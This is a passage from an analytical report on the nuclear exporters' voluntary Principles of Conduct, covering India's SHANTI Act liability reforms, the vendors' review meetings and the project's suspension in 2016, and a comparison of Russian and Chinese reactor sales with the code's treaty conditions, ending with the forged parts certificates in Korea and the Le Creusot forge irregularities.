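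Liability was not the only obstacle. The planned 9,900-megawatt French project at Jaitapur has made no progress for years. The Indian Express' *SHANTI act push* cites the high expected price of the plant's electricity as one of the main reasons.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 Act with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which also opened the ownership and operation of nuclear plants to private Indian companies. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) linked the liability changes to India's obligations under the supplementary convention. The table compares the two laws with clause 4.1, using Toppo's summary and the law firm's figures.

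| What clause 4.1 asks | 2010 Act | 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Only the operator is liable | The operator could recover money from a supplier of defective equipment | The operator can recover money only if a contract allows it or someone meant to cause the damage |
| Adequate limits | 15 billion rupees for any reactor above a very small size | 1 billion to 30 billion rupees, depending on the plant's size |
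| A state guarantee | The government pays above the operator's limit | The same, up to 300 million special drawing rights in total |
| Fair treatment of foreign victims | Covers damage within India's jurisdiction | Also covers damage abroad, under certain conditions |

The new law is closer to the Principles, but victims gain less from it than suppliers do. People in neighbouring countries can now claim in some cases. The liability limit for the largest plants doubled in rupees, but the rupee had lost about half its value against the dollar since 2010, so the limit is still worth only about a third of a billion dollars. The operator's limit fell for the smallest power reactors. *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (Sharma, 2026) credits the Act with answering long-standing demands for reform but says it dilutes liability.

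The Wire, an Indian news site, objected that the Act deletes the clause on defective equipment and bars civil courts from hearing matters that the law assigns to the government or to claims commissioners. Victims can still claim compensation under the Act, but they lose a possible way to get more.

Operators may still negotiate a right of recourse in their contracts. A large state company ordering several reactors might get one. A new private operator buying its first plant probably has less bargaining power, and Wittman's account suggests that vendors would resist.

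The government published draft rules under the Act on 14 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *India’s Electricity Sector Quarterly Round-Up July-September 2026*, they would replace the 2011 liability rules. Asianet Newsable's *Govt's draft SHANTI Rules, 2026, propose strict nuke operator liability* reports that operators would have to maintain insurance or other financial security until they had removed all spent fuel from the storage pool. Operators that pledged shares or bonds would have to pledge securities worth a third more than the amount secured. An expert group that includes representatives of the public interest would review the liability limits every five years. Some government-owned plants would need no insurance because the government would assume their liability.

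The draft is stricter than the Principles on one point. Business Standard's *Nuclear draft rules set safety norms for private operators* reports that a foreign design would need approval from the regulator in its country of origin and would have to be already operating somewhere. The Principles allow first-of-a-kind reactors.

The rules were still not final when French and Indian officials discussed new reactors in September. In late October, the law firm King, Stubb & Kasiva wrote in *Small Modular Reactors In India* (2026) that commercial projects still depended on the Act's commencement provisions, the implementing rules and individual approvals.

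### Whether the Principles influenced India

India eventually did roughly what JAEA had said it would need to do, but little evidence connects this with the Principles. The suppliers' objections predate the code. South First, which carried the same article as The Wire, says that the American nuclear lobby was already pressing for weaker provisions on supplier liability when parliament passed the 2010 Act. The Bharatiya Janata Party, then in opposition, joined the left in resisting this pressure, but it led the government that removed the clause in 2025.

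By then India had other reasons to act. It wanted 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047 and needed private companies to help build it, and ThePrint reported that the right of recourse had become a major obstacle for them. India was also in difficult trade negotiations with the Trump administration, which was demanding more business for American companies. Carnegie had suspended the Principles nine years earlier.

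Indian experts at TERI discussed the code soon after its launch, but worried mainly that it might become another restrictive club, in which buyers would accept exports only from companies that had signed. Foreign suppliers had written the code without any Indian company's help, so it was unlikely to persuade a parliament that had just chosen to hold those suppliers responsible.

The Principles may have helped vendors present their position as an international standard instead of a commercial demand, and any private conversations in which they did so would not be on the public record. But vendors could make the same argument by citing the supplementary convention, which had the authority of a treaty, and American trade pressure gave India a more immediate reason to change its law. India would probably have done so at about the same time without the Principles.

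## Review meetings, revisions and suspension, 2011 to 2026

At the launch in September 2011, Ariel Levite predicted that peer reviews and the wide availability of the text would bring "peer and public scrutiny", according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The vendors held six review meetings over the next three years and revised the Principles at each one. The reviews gave companies some peer scrutiny, but the public learned very little from them. Carnegie suspended the project in 2016.

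### How the reviews worked

Perkovich and Radzinsky described the procedure in their 2012 article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. In January 2011, eight months before the launch, the participants had set up a secretariat to organise the meetings, answer the press and brief governments and other interested groups. The companies paid for the secretariat and the meetings in equal annual shares, regardless of their foreign orders.

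Each company assessed how well it was applying the Principles internally and presented its findings at the meeting. The other vendors, the outside experts and Carnegie's staff could then ask questions. Perkovich and Radzinsky compared this with the peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. They thought companies would follow the Principles more closely if they expected questions from colleagues and wanted to improve.

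The vendors planned to meet every six months and roughly managed it, with gaps of between five and eight months.

| Meeting | Main points on record |
|---|---|
| Moscow, December 2011 | Carnegie and the vendors planned to settle the review procedure |
| Pittsburgh, July 2012 | Babcock & Wilcox, an American maker of small reactors and components, adopted the Principles that month |
| Tokyo, January 2013 | The vendors agreed the version that AREVA prepared for its suppliers |
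| Toronto, September 2013 | The vendors added a reference on safety culture and received a Chinese observer |
| Brussels, March 2014 | The expected theme was what vendors want from countries new to nuclear power |
| Seoul, October 2014 | The vendors agreed the version in force from January 2015 |

The 2015 text lists no meeting after Seoul, and JAIF was still distributing that text in 2020. If the vendors met again, they probably did not change the wording.

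### The Toronto meeting

The fullest public account of a review meeting is the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *World's Leading Nuclear Power Plant Exporting Companies Hold Fourth Meeting* (2013). Candu Energy and Bruce Power hosted the meeting on 25 and 26 September, and Carnegie chaired it.

Carnegie named seven of the 12 adopters as attending: Babcock & Wilcox, Candu, GE Hitachi, Hitachi-GE, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Rusatom Overseas and Toshiba. It did not list AREVA, ATMEA, the Korea Electric Power Company (KEPCO), Westinghouse or Mitsubishi's American subsidiary, and gave no reason for their absence. Some of the absentees had a parent company that attended, but AREVA and KEPCO did not, and KEPCO was then building the first nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates. The Principles did not require anyone to attend, and a vendor that stays away from a review cannot answer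 questions there about its sales.

The guests included Michael Binder, who headed Canada's nuclear regulator; Richard Meserve and André-Claude Lacoste, former heads of the American and French regulators; and Duncan Hawthorne, who ran Bruce Power and was president of WANO, the operators' association. Roger Howsley of the World Institute for Nuclear Security described his organisation's projects. The experts suggested ways to advance the review process and broaden its scope "in support of public safety". The companies discussed these suggestions at length and put them on the agenda for the next meeting, but Carnegie did not disclose what they were. The participants also discussed a case study of a successful nuclear power programme in a country that was not publicly named.

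In December 2013 Hitachi-GE, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries gave Japan's Atomic Energy Commission a list of guests at all the review meetings held so far. Besides those in Toronto, it included WANO's managing director, a law professor from Georgetown University and an adviser to the Sloan Foundation, which had helped fund the project. It did not include anyone from a country buying its first reactor, from a group critical of nuclear power or from the IAEA, which the vendors had invited. An ambassador from the United Arab Emirates had attended the drafting talks, but no customer state was represented when the vendors described how they were treating their customers. The experts could question a company's presentation, but nobody there knew the sale from the buyer's side.

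China's State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation sent an observer to Toronto while it considered adopting the Principles. As the first Chinese adopter, it would have partly filled the most serious gap in the membership. It is not on the final list of adopters, and in 2015 it merged into a larger state company.

### What the public could learn

The secretariat published each new version of the Principles and some news of the meetings. It also planned to post a general report on implementation twice a year, after removing anything that could identify a company. Perkovich and Radzinsky mentioned that one such report was already online in late 2012 and that a second was forthcoming. The companies' own assessments stayed private, as did the questions they faced and any disagreements about a particular buyer.

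Perkovich and Radzinsky themselves called unpublished self-assessment the least credible form of monitoring. If a vendor had admitted in Pittsburgh that its sales staff had never heard of the Principles, the secretariat might have reported only that some companies were still training employees. A government choosing between two bids could not have told from that report which bidder had the problem.

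Removing the names also changes who bears the loss from a broken promise. In the earlier hypothetical example, vendor A gained $250 million by signing a contract too early and stood to lose $400 million if others found out. If outsiders learned only that one of the 12 adopters had cheated, they might distrust all 12 equally. A would then lose about $33 million, as would each of the 11 companies that had kept their word.

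Defenders of the Principles reply that vendors have strong reasons of their own to comply. Perkovich and Radzinsky argued that every company had a "deeply vested interest" in applying the Principles consistently, because one more disaster could hurt them all. This is persuasive where the plant itself is concerned, since a vendor whose design fails will have trouble selling that design again, regardless of what it has published.

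It is less persuasive for the conditions on the customer state. If the regulator in a country new to nuclear power proves too weak, the consequences may appear 20 years after the sale, and people may blame the operator or the government before the vendor. Commercial interest may even work against these conditions, since a strict vendor can lose the order.

Perkovich and Radzinsky wrote that the Principles' success depended on openness by the companies and scrutiny by customers, regulators, financiers and civil society. They did not claim that reputation alone would be enough, and they wrote that the participants hoped "eventually" to find more transparent ways of demonstrating compliance. There was a reasonable case for starting in private, since companies admit mistakes more readily when their customers are not listening. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also keeps its evaluations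 private, but it sends its own inspectors and is backed by a regulator.

The promised openness does not seem to have come. After the Toronto meeting, the three Japanese vendors reported a general policy of strengthening the Principles' credibility and transparency. But the 2015 text does not require vendors to publish anything about a sale, and it includes no complaints procedure and no way to expel a company. The reviews probably helped vendors that wanted to apply the Principles and needed ideas, but they gave people outside the meetings no way to tell whether a vendor was applying the Principles.

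### What companies did internally

According to the three Japanese vendors, each company had to adopt internal rules, keep them up to date, train staff, and tell customers, suppliers and other interested parties about the Principles. A company could do all of this without ever turning down a customer. None of these tasks involved recording why the company judged a country ready for a reactor, although such a record would have been the best evidence for a review meeting to examine. The tasks were still worth doing, because a salesperson who has never heard of a condition will not apply it, and a condition that nobody is responsible for checking is easy to forget during a long negotiation.

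The vendors revised the text six times between December 2011 and October 2014, which probably made updating their internal rules burdensome. They eventually agreed that each revision would take effect on the following 1 January, so a company would have to change its rules at most once a year.

Little is public about how each company carried out the tasks. JAIF's copy of the project description states that every company had informed its employees. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries published a page on its Japanese website about its activities under the Principles. At the Toronto meeting, the companies under review praised one another's presentations and welcomed "steady progress" by all vendors, including recent adopters and those going through corporate changes.

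AREVA's "recommendation letter" to its suppliers is a rare example of a vendor document prepared for people outside the company. It is now on the website of Framatome, the successor to AREVA's reactor business. AREVA's copy contains the January 2013 text, so a supplier reading it would miss the later clause on quality assurance throughout the supply chain, the addition that affects suppliers most.

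### How the text changed

The *Nuclear Law Bulletin* reprinted the July 2012 version alongside Perkovich and Radzinsky's article. They describe that version as already having the six chapters and the main conditions on treaties and regulation found in the January 2013 version. The larger changes came between January 2013 and January 2015. The table compares AREVA's copy with the later *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct*.

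| Subject | January 2013 | January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles | Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles |
| Safety and physical protection conventions | The customer state is, or will become, a "party" | An "active party" |
| Plants already sold | No clause | Three clauses on safety improvements (1.8 to 1.10) |
| Components and suppliers | Components meet appropriate nuclear standards | They also meet the vendor's specifications, and its quality assurance rules cover the supply chain |
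| Security | Physical security only | Physical and cyber security |
| Customer state's promises on security | Kept "in a timely fashion" | Kept "in a timely fashion and in good faith" |
| Safety culture | An IAEA report | The same report, with WANO's guidance in a footnote |

The code grew from 46 to 49 numbered clauses, and all three additions concern plants already sold. The chapters on waste, compensation, nonproliferation and ethics stayed essentially the same. Principle 4, on compensation, therefore kept its wording while India and its suppliers were still arguing over liability.

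Carnegie's account of Toronto mentions only the WANO reference as a change to the text, so the vendors probably made most of the other changes at Brussels or Seoul in 2014. The reference is mild. Vendors "can also draw attention to" WANO's guidance on the habits of an organisation that takes safety seriously.

#### The lessons of Fukushima

By January 2013 the Principles covered severe accidents, emergency response and extreme hazards at the site. They also cited the IAEA's 2012 design requirements and the action plan it adopted after the Fukushima accident.

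The clauses on plants already sold may have resulted from the vendors' promise to keep revising the text as more became known about the accident, though neither version gives a reason for them. General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi had supplied the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, which dated from the 1970s. A code limited to new sales would not have covered plants of that age. Clause 1.8 has no cut-off date, so it also covers plants sold decades before the vendor adopted the Principles.

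This was the largest extension of the vendors' duties in any recorded revision, but an operator short of money could still receive a good list of improvements and make none of them.

#### Cyber security

In 2013 vendors promised only to include security provisions in their designs. By 2015 these provisions had to be "comprehensive" and cover cyber security. The customer state's threat analysis also had to consider cyberattacks, and the optional help with security now extended to protecting sensitive information.

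#### The wider title

The vendors did not explain in the text why they added "and Reactor" to the title. They may have wanted to attract companies that sell a small reactor without the rest of the power station. The numbered clauses still refer to contracts for a "nuclear power plant", so a company that supplied only the reactor could argue that the conditions on the customer state did not apply to its contracts.

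#### What the revisions left alone

In these two years, the vendors made two of their conditions on the customer state stricter by replacing "party" with "active party", and added no new ones. They did not define "active party", so the vendor would decide whether a country qualified, as it did for most of the other conditions. A country that joins a safety convention and then skips its meetings is presumably not active, but one that attends and submits reports with little detail might be.

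### The handover and the suspension

At the launch, Levite said that the vendors would take over daily operation of the Principles from Carnegie after the Moscow meeting in December 2011, and that Carnegie would keep "a modest supportive role", according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The handover seems to have been partial. The vendors paid for the secretariat, which convened the meetings. But Carnegie still chaired the Toronto meeting nearly two years after the planned transfer, and one of the meeting's two press contacts was at Carnegie. No vendor or trade association is known to have taken over the reviews when Carnegie withdrew. Relying on Carnegie had given the companies the advantages of a neutral convener, but it also left the process dependent on an organisation that sold no reactors and could stop whenever it chose.

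Carnegie states on its archived project page that it suspended the project in 2016. It gives no reason, and no vendor is known to have given one publicly. The word "suspended" allows for a revival, but ten years later there is no sign of one.

In 2012, Perkovich and Radzinsky expected restructuring and staff turnover to remove the people who understood the Principles, and they thought that an industry short of money would find it hard to keep senior managers interested. Both problems had grown by 2016. AREVA lost nearly €5 billion in 2014, and the French government arranged for the state utility EDF to take over its reactor business. Toshiba was dealing with an accounting scandal. Babcock & Wilcox had cut spending on its small reactor and then split in two. Relations between Russia and the other vendors' governments had also deteriorated after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the month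 of the Brussels meeting.

Any of these events could have made the meetings harder to sustain, but no document connects them to Carnegie's decision. Carnegie's own priorities or funding may have mattered more. Westinghouse's bankruptcy cannot explain the suspension because it came a year later.

### What became of the adopters

The final list of adopters had 12 names, two more than at the launch. One addition was Mitsubishi Nuclear Energy Systems, a subsidiary of an existing adopter. Rusatom Overseas replaced Atomstroyexport as the Russian adopter. Babcock & Wilcox was therefore the only independent company to join after 2011.

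| Adopter | Later history |
|---|---|
| AREVA | EDF took control of its reactor business, which took the name Framatome in 2018 |
| ATMEA | Never built a reactor |
| Babcock & Wilcox | Split in 2015; its nuclear side, BWX Technologies, gave up the mPower small reactor in 2017 |
| Candu Energy | Its owner, SNC-Lavalin, renamed itself AtkinsRéalis in 2023 |
| GE Hitachi and Hitachi-GE | General Electric's interest in both passed to GE Vernova in 2024 |
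| KEPCO | Remained under state control |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and its American subsidiary | The parent company kept its nuclear business |
| Rusatom Overseas | Its parent, the state group Rosatom, reorganised its export companies |
| Toshiba | Moved its nuclear business into Toshiba Energy Systems & Solutions in 2017; private investors bought the parent company in 2023 |
| Westinghouse | Filed for bankruptcy in 2017; Toshiba sold it to the investment firm Brookfield in 2018, and Brookfield's renewable energy arm and the uranium producer Cameco bought it in 2023 |

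The Principles do not deal with changes of ownership. A new owner could keep the internal rules, drop them, or never find out about them. Adopting the Principles had created no legal duty, so a buyer's lawyers would have had little reason to list them among the company's obligations. JAIF's 2020 copy of the project history adds a note that AREVA is "currently Framatome", but the note does not show that Framatome renewed AREVA's promise.

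### Traces of the Principles in 2026

The Principles lasted longest in Japan. In March 2016 Masahito Yoshimura of Hitachi-GE presented them to the member companies of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). Four years later the three Japanese vendors restated their commitment on JAIF's web page, *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct (NuPoC)* (2020). Toshiba did so through Toshiba Energy Systems & Solutions, so in this case a successor company took on the promise. JAIF last edited the page in April 2023, and it was still online in late 2026.

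The page is the clearest evidence that any vendor still publicly supports the Principles, but it does little to show that anyone applies them, and nobody is known to be reviewing how the three vendors keep their pledge. JAIF introduces the page as part of its work to help the Japanese nuclear industry expand overseas. The accompanying documents are out of date. JAIF's copy of the project description still states that companies "engage in periodic implementation review meetings", four years after Carnegie suspended the project. The list of adopters in JAIF's history still includes Atomstroyexport and leaves out Babcock & Wilcox.

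Outside Japan, the visible traces of the Principles are old documents, chiefly Carnegie's archived page and the AREVA letter on Framatome's website. Companies may still have internal rules based on the Principles, since compliance departments can keep a procedure long after people forget its origin, but they do not seem to publicize any such rules.

Few if any newer sellers of small reactors adopted the Principles, and no start-up in the field appears on Carnegie's final list. In 2012 the secretariat had begun talks with companies that hoped to export such reactors, and Perkovich and Radzinsky wrote that other companies were welcome to follow Babcock & Wilcox. Some established adopters were developing small reactors themselves, so their commitment could cover those sales. JAIF's history still describes adoption as open to new exporters "through a review process", but companies that wanted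 to join after 2016 had no functioning process to apply through.

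## Reactor sales since 2011 measured against the Principles

The review meetings were closed, but outsiders can check three conditions in the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* by comparing the vendors' reactor sales with the treaties each buyer had joined at the time of sale. Clause 1.1 concerns the Convention on Nuclear Safety, clause 2.6 the 2005 amendment to the convention on physical protection, and clause 3.2 the joint convention on spent fuel and waste. A country that has joined all three may still be unready for a reactor, but these are the conditions a vendor could most easily apply, so a vendor that overlooked them probably did not apply the vaguer ones strictly.

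Nearly all the relevant sales were Russian. Schepers (2019), in *Russia's Nuclear Energy Exports*, reports that Westinghouse had signed no new contract since 2007, and that Framatome would have only one contract left after finishing its work in Finland and China. That contract was for Hinkley Point in Britain, which had joined all three treaties by 2010. South Korea sold reactors to the United Arab Emirates in 2009, before the Principles existed. Rosatom, the state group that includes Atomstroyexport and Rusatom Overseas, was selling to newcomers with a package of loans, training, fuel and help with safety and security rules. The record therefore mainly tests one state-owned vendor, and cannot show how Westinghouse or the Japanese companies would have treated a first-time buyer whose order they badly needed.

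### Seven Russian sales

The Dutch government's treaty database lists the date on which each state joined the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* and the *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management*. The amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, so for earlier sales the table counts a state as having joined if it had ratified the amendment by the time of the sale.

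| Buyer | Date of contract | Safety convention | Physical protection amendment | Spent fuel and waste convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | October 2011, final version July 2012 | Yes (1998) | No, joined 2023 | Yes (2002) |
| Iran | November 2014 | No, still outside in 2026 | No, still outside in 2026 | No, still outside in 2026 |
| Hungary | December 2014 | Yes (1996) | Yes (2008) | Yes (1998) |
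| Bangladesh | December 2015 | Yes (1995) | No, joined 2017 | No, joined 2025 |
| Egypt | December 2017 | No, joined 2023 | No, still outside in 2026 | No, still outside in 2026 |
| China | June 2018 | Yes (1996) | Yes (2009) | Yes (2006) |
| Uzbekistan | September 2018 | No, joined 2025 | Yes (2013) | Yes (2009) |

When they signed, the seven buyers lacked ten memberships in total. They have since gained five, and the five still missing are those of Iran and Egypt. Hungary and China, which had run reactors for decades, already had all the memberships when they signed.

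Only the Belarusian contract dates from the years when the vendors were still reviewing one another. Atomstroyexport signed it on 11 October 2011, less than four weeks after adopting the Principles, according to World Nuclear News' *Contract signed for Belarusian reactors* (2011). The fuller general contract followed in July 2012, according to Interfax's *Russia and Belarus sign general contract for development of Belarusian NPP* (2012). Belarus had belonged to the safety convention since 1998, and the IAEA's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (2018) confirms that it ratified the waste convention in 2002. But it joined the physical protection amendment, which sets stronger rules for guarding plants, only in September 2023, when both reactors were already supplying electricity. The Principles do not define a "timely" promise, but accepting these rules after the plant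 had started running was late by any ordinary standard.

Bangladesh did better, joining the security amendment about 18 months after signing and the waste convention in September 2025. Its first reactor had still not started in August 2026, when Sputnik's Chinese service quoted Rosatom's chief executive, Alexey Likhachev, as saying that the company was preparing to launch it. Bangladesh also has a partial answer to the problem of spent fuel. According to Schepers, Russia is the only supplier able to take fuel back from foreign customers. It stores and reprocesses the fuel, keeps the plutonium and returns the radioactive waste, so Bangladesh will need somewhere to put the waste but fewer facilities than a country that keeps its fuel. This is more help than vendors are expected to give under the Principles, though Russia passed the law that permits it in 2001, seven years before the talks on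 the Principles began.

#### Egypt and Uzbekistan

Egypt is the clearest example of clause 1.1 working as the vendors wrote it. Egypt had signed the safety convention in 1994 but had not ratified it when Rosatom signed a contract in December 2017. The clause permitted the sale because a signature is a reasonable indication that a state intends to join. Egypt ratified the convention almost six years after the contract, while the plant was still under construction.

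The other conditions look worse. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets Egypt, Arab Republic of* (2026) lists Egypt as a non-party to the waste convention, the original physical protection convention of 1980 and its security amendment. Clause 3.2 allows a vendor to accept a state that applies the waste convention's principles without joining it. Clause 2.6 has no such alternative, so Rosatom would have to argue that Egypt will still join in a timely fashion, although more than eight years have passed since the contract. The factsheet also lists Egypt as a party to the original Vienna Convention on liability, but not to its amending protocol or the Convention on Supplementary Compensation. A vendor would have had to rely on Egypt's domestic liability law to satisfy Principle 4.

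Uzbekistan, by contrast, did not join the safety convention until April 2025, years after it had joined the waste convention and the security amendment. Rosatom was just starting construction there in August 2026, so Uzbekistan will have been a member for years before any reactor runs. The sale met clause 1.1 only if Uzbekistan had told the Russian side by September 2018 that it intended to join.

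#### What Russia asked of its customers

Schepers finds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the only treaty Russia's framework agreements require customer states to join, and that India is exempt from this requirement. Russia encourages its customers to join the safety and security conventions but does not insist. It also did not ask Iran or Egypt for an Additional Protocol.

Russia lent its customers so much that it could reasonably have insisted on ratification, which would have placed little burden on them. It lent Belarus $10 billion for its plant, Hungary $10 billion of an estimated $12 billion, and Egypt $25 billion of the $30 billion cost of its reactors, and it covered about 90 per cent of the cost in Bangladesh. Russian state loans also bypass the environmental and social checks that OECD governments apply to export credit, because Russia is not an OECD member.

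Schepers nevertheless thinks it "disingenuous" to single out Russia, since other suppliers deal with most of the same countries and few officially ask for more. The United States, for example, has a nuclear cooperation agreement with Egypt. Schepers reports that when some called for the safety convention to become mandatory, the resistance came from suppliers. This does not quite contradict clause 1.1, because vendors could prefer a condition they applied themselves to one that governments imposed. It does suggest that exporters did not regard membership of the convention as essential to a sale. Schepers also warns that some of Russia's customers have a worrying record on safety and security norms, and she holds the suppliers responsible for dealing with it.

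### Iran

In September 2011 AFP reported that the safety-convention clause would rule out sales to Iran, and that the Principles, if vendors followed them, would force such states to join the convention. Iran was already a Russian customer. The German company Siemens KWU had begun two reactors at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf, in 1975 and abandoned them in 1979. Russia later agreed to finish the first, which was connected to the grid on 4 September 2011, eleven days before Carnegie launched the Principles. The conditions on customer states apply before a vendor signs a contract, so they did not cover this earlier sale.

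#### The 2014 contract

The first real test of the Principles came on 11 November 2014 (DW, *Russia, Iran sign nuclear reactor deal*, 2014), when NIAEP-ASE, a Rosatom subsidiary formed around Atomstroyexport, signed a contract with an Iranian state company for two more reactors at Bushehr. According to World Nuclear News' *Russia to build eight more reactors in Iran*, the two governments' nuclear agencies also signed a protocol covering up to eight new units, four at Bushehr and four at another site. The parties had not yet settled the reactor model, price or timetable for the first two.

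Many of the published terms fit the Principles. The whole project would be under IAEA safeguards. Russia would supply fuel for the life of the plants and take it back after use, and Iran would use that fuel only in those reactors. Rosatom would train Iranian staff to run and service the plants, as well as specialists in regulating nuclear safety. But Rosatom described the safeguards as the same as those for the first Bushehr unit, which it had started building long before the Principles, so these terms are weak evidence that the code changed anything.

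World Nuclear News reported no commitment by Iran to join the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Iran had not joined by 2014, and in August 2026 the Dutch database did not list it even as a signatory. This leaves open whether Iran had "indicated its intention" to join before the contract. A private letter or an oral assurance would have been enough, but only if Iran gave it before the contract was signed, since the vendor has to satisfy itself before it signs.

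Rosatom could defend the sale in two ways, but neither is very convincing. It could say that Iran had given such an assurance and can still keep it because the new reactors are not running yet. That would technically be sufficient, but by the time of the sale Iran had operated its first reactor for three years without joining. Or Rosatom could point out that the Russian adopter in 2014 was Rusatom Overseas, and that another subsidiary signed the contract. But Atomstroyexport had adopted the Principles in 2011, and a code would be of little use if a group could avoid it by having a different subsidiary sign.

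Clause 1.1 probably played no part in the decision. Russia does not make the safety convention a condition of its agreements with any customer, and Rosatom's public assurances about Iran dealt with proliferation, which was what worried foreign governments. There is no proof of this, because any internal assessment Rosatom may have made is not public.

#### What the other clauses required

Iran also met one of the descriptions in the appendix to Principle 5, because the IAEA's board had found in 2005 that it was not complying with its safeguards agreement. (The board made the same finding again in June 2025.) Under clause 5.5, Rosatom then had to follow the instructions of the Russian government, which owned it and had negotiated the deal. The clause therefore could not have stopped the sale, since Rosatom could comply with it by carrying out the contract.

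The timing was also awkward for the other vendors. At Seoul on 22 October 2014 they agreed the version of the text with the stricter "active party" wording in clause 1.1, and Rosatom signed with Iran 20 days later. No review meeting is recorded after Seoul, so there is no known occasion when another company could have asked Rosatom how it had judged its customer. The same is true of every later sale in the table.

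#### War and further plans

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, interrupted construction at Bushehr. Rosatom had 639 specialists there before the war, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, and evacuated most of them in March. By 8 May work on the second reactor was gradually resuming with about 2,200 Iranian contractors and 20 Rosatom employees, as Eruygur (2026) reported in *Russia's Rosatom says construction of 2nd power unit at Iran's Bushehr plant*. Rosatom's factories had kept making equipment throughout. The vessel and other parts of the second reactor were more than 60 per cent complete, and Rosatom planned to start shipping key equipment in 2027.

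In July Likhachev said that strikes had targeted Bushehr province but had not hit the construction site, according to *Construction of New Units at Bushehr Nuclear Plant Continues* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In August he hoped to have 100 staff there by the autumn if the fighting did not resume. Rosatom gave the safety of its workers as its reason for waiting. Clause 2.5 calls for a threat analysis that takes account of "conditions in the region", but it applies before the contract, so it does not require a vendor to reconsider the design after a war.

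Rosatom wants to sell Iran more reactors. Kommersant reported in September 2026 that a second plant, with four large units totalling 5,000 megawatts, was being designed, and that Rosatom had given Iran a draft agreement on small reactors. On 28 October the Russian news agency Prime reported that the company still hoped to build large and small units beyond Bushehr "sooner or later". If Rosatom still followed the Principles, it would have to apply clause 1.1 again before each new contract.

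### China's sales to Pakistan

The China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) never adopted the Principles, so its exports can be compared with those of vendors that did. Its main customer was Pakistan. CNNC had already supplied reactors at Chashma, in Punjab, and began work on two more there in 2011. It agreed in 2013 to build two much larger ones near Karachi, and started building a fifth unit at Chashma at the end of 2024.

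When Pakistan bought the Karachi reactors, it belonged to only one of the three treaties, the safety convention, which it had joined in 1997. It joined the security amendment in March 2016, three years after the Karachi contract, and remains outside the waste convention. Bangladesh had the same record when it bought from Rosatom two years after Pakistan's purchase, and Rosatom's customers Iran and Egypt had worse ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bangladesh, because Pakistan had been running reactors since the 1970s and had an experienced regulator. Still, one could not tell from these buyers' treaty memberships which vendor had adopted the Principles.

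The important difference concerns nonproliferation. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accepts safeguards only at particular sites. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have called for safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. China joined the group in 2004 and has argued that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covers its later sales, but other governments have disputed this.

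An adopter that sold to Pakistan on the same argument would have had difficulty reconciling the sale with the preamble, under which vendors export "strictly in compliance" with those guidelines. But Schepers recalls that Russia made a similar argument about its first reactors in India, claiming that it had settled the deal before the 1992 rule, and that the United States strongly contested this. In both cases the seller's government decided how to read the guidelines. A Chinese signature on the Principles would probably not have changed that, since vendors that adopt the code agree to follow their own governments' export policies.

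### Forged and faulty quality records

The clauses on components and suppliers cover the vendor's own work, which it controls much more than it does the parliament of a buyer's country. Under the 2015 text, a vendor uses components made to its specifications (1.5.5), applies its own quality assurance rules to the whole supply chain (1.5.6), and seeks contract terms requiring subcontractors to be qualified and properly managed (1.7.5 and 1.7.6). Two adopters, KEPCO and AREVA, had serious failures in this area.

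#### South Korea, 2012 and 2013

In November 2012 the South Korean government disclosed that, over roughly ten years, suppliers had delivered thousands of parts with forged quality certificates to nuclear plants owned by Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a KEPCO subsidiary. The government shut two reactors while workers replaced the parts. In May 2013 the nuclear regulator found that test results for safety-related control cables had also been forged, and ordered more reactors to close or stay closed. Officials established the forgeries, and courts later convicted some of those involved, but these findings do not show that KEPCO's senior managers knew.

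All of these plants were domestic, and the Principles apply to exports. The scandal still mattered to the United Arab Emirates, where KEPCO was building four reactors modeled on Shin Kori 3 and 4 in Korea. Some of the suspect cables had gone into those two Korean units, and replacing the cables delayed both. The Emirati buyer would have wanted to know whether the same suppliers were working on its plant, but forged documents at the reference plant do not prove that similar parts reached the export project.

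The January 2013 text of the Principles, agreed between the two disclosures, required components to meet nuclear standards but did not mention quality assurance throughout the supply chain. By January 2015 the vendors had added a clause on it. They gave no reason, but they may well have had South Korea in mind. If so, this is one of the few signs that one adopter's failure led the vendors to improve the code.

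The added clause might not have caught the forgeries, because quality assurance systems rely heavily on certificates and the Korean suppliers had forged theirs. To detect this, someone had to retest the parts or compare the documents with the laboratory's original records. The Principles leave such checks to the vendor, and outsiders don't learn whether the vendor carried them out.

#### Le Creusot, 2016

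AREVA could not blame a subcontractor for the irregularities at the Le Creusot forge in Burgundy, which it had owned since 2006. The forge makes very large steel parts for reactors. After problems emerged with the steel in a new French reactor vessel, the French regulator pressed AREVA to review the forge's past work. In 2016 AREVA disclosed irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files, some dating from the 1960s. In some cases the forge's records did not match the results it had given to customers.

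The regulator suspended its approval of a steam generator at the Fessenheim plant because of the irregularities, and the plant's second reactor stayed shut for almost two years. Operators were able to justify keeping many of the components in service, since a part with an irregular file is not always dangerous. Unlike the Korean forgeries, the case directly involved exports, because Le Creusot had supplied parts to plants in other countries, where regulators had to carry out their own checks.

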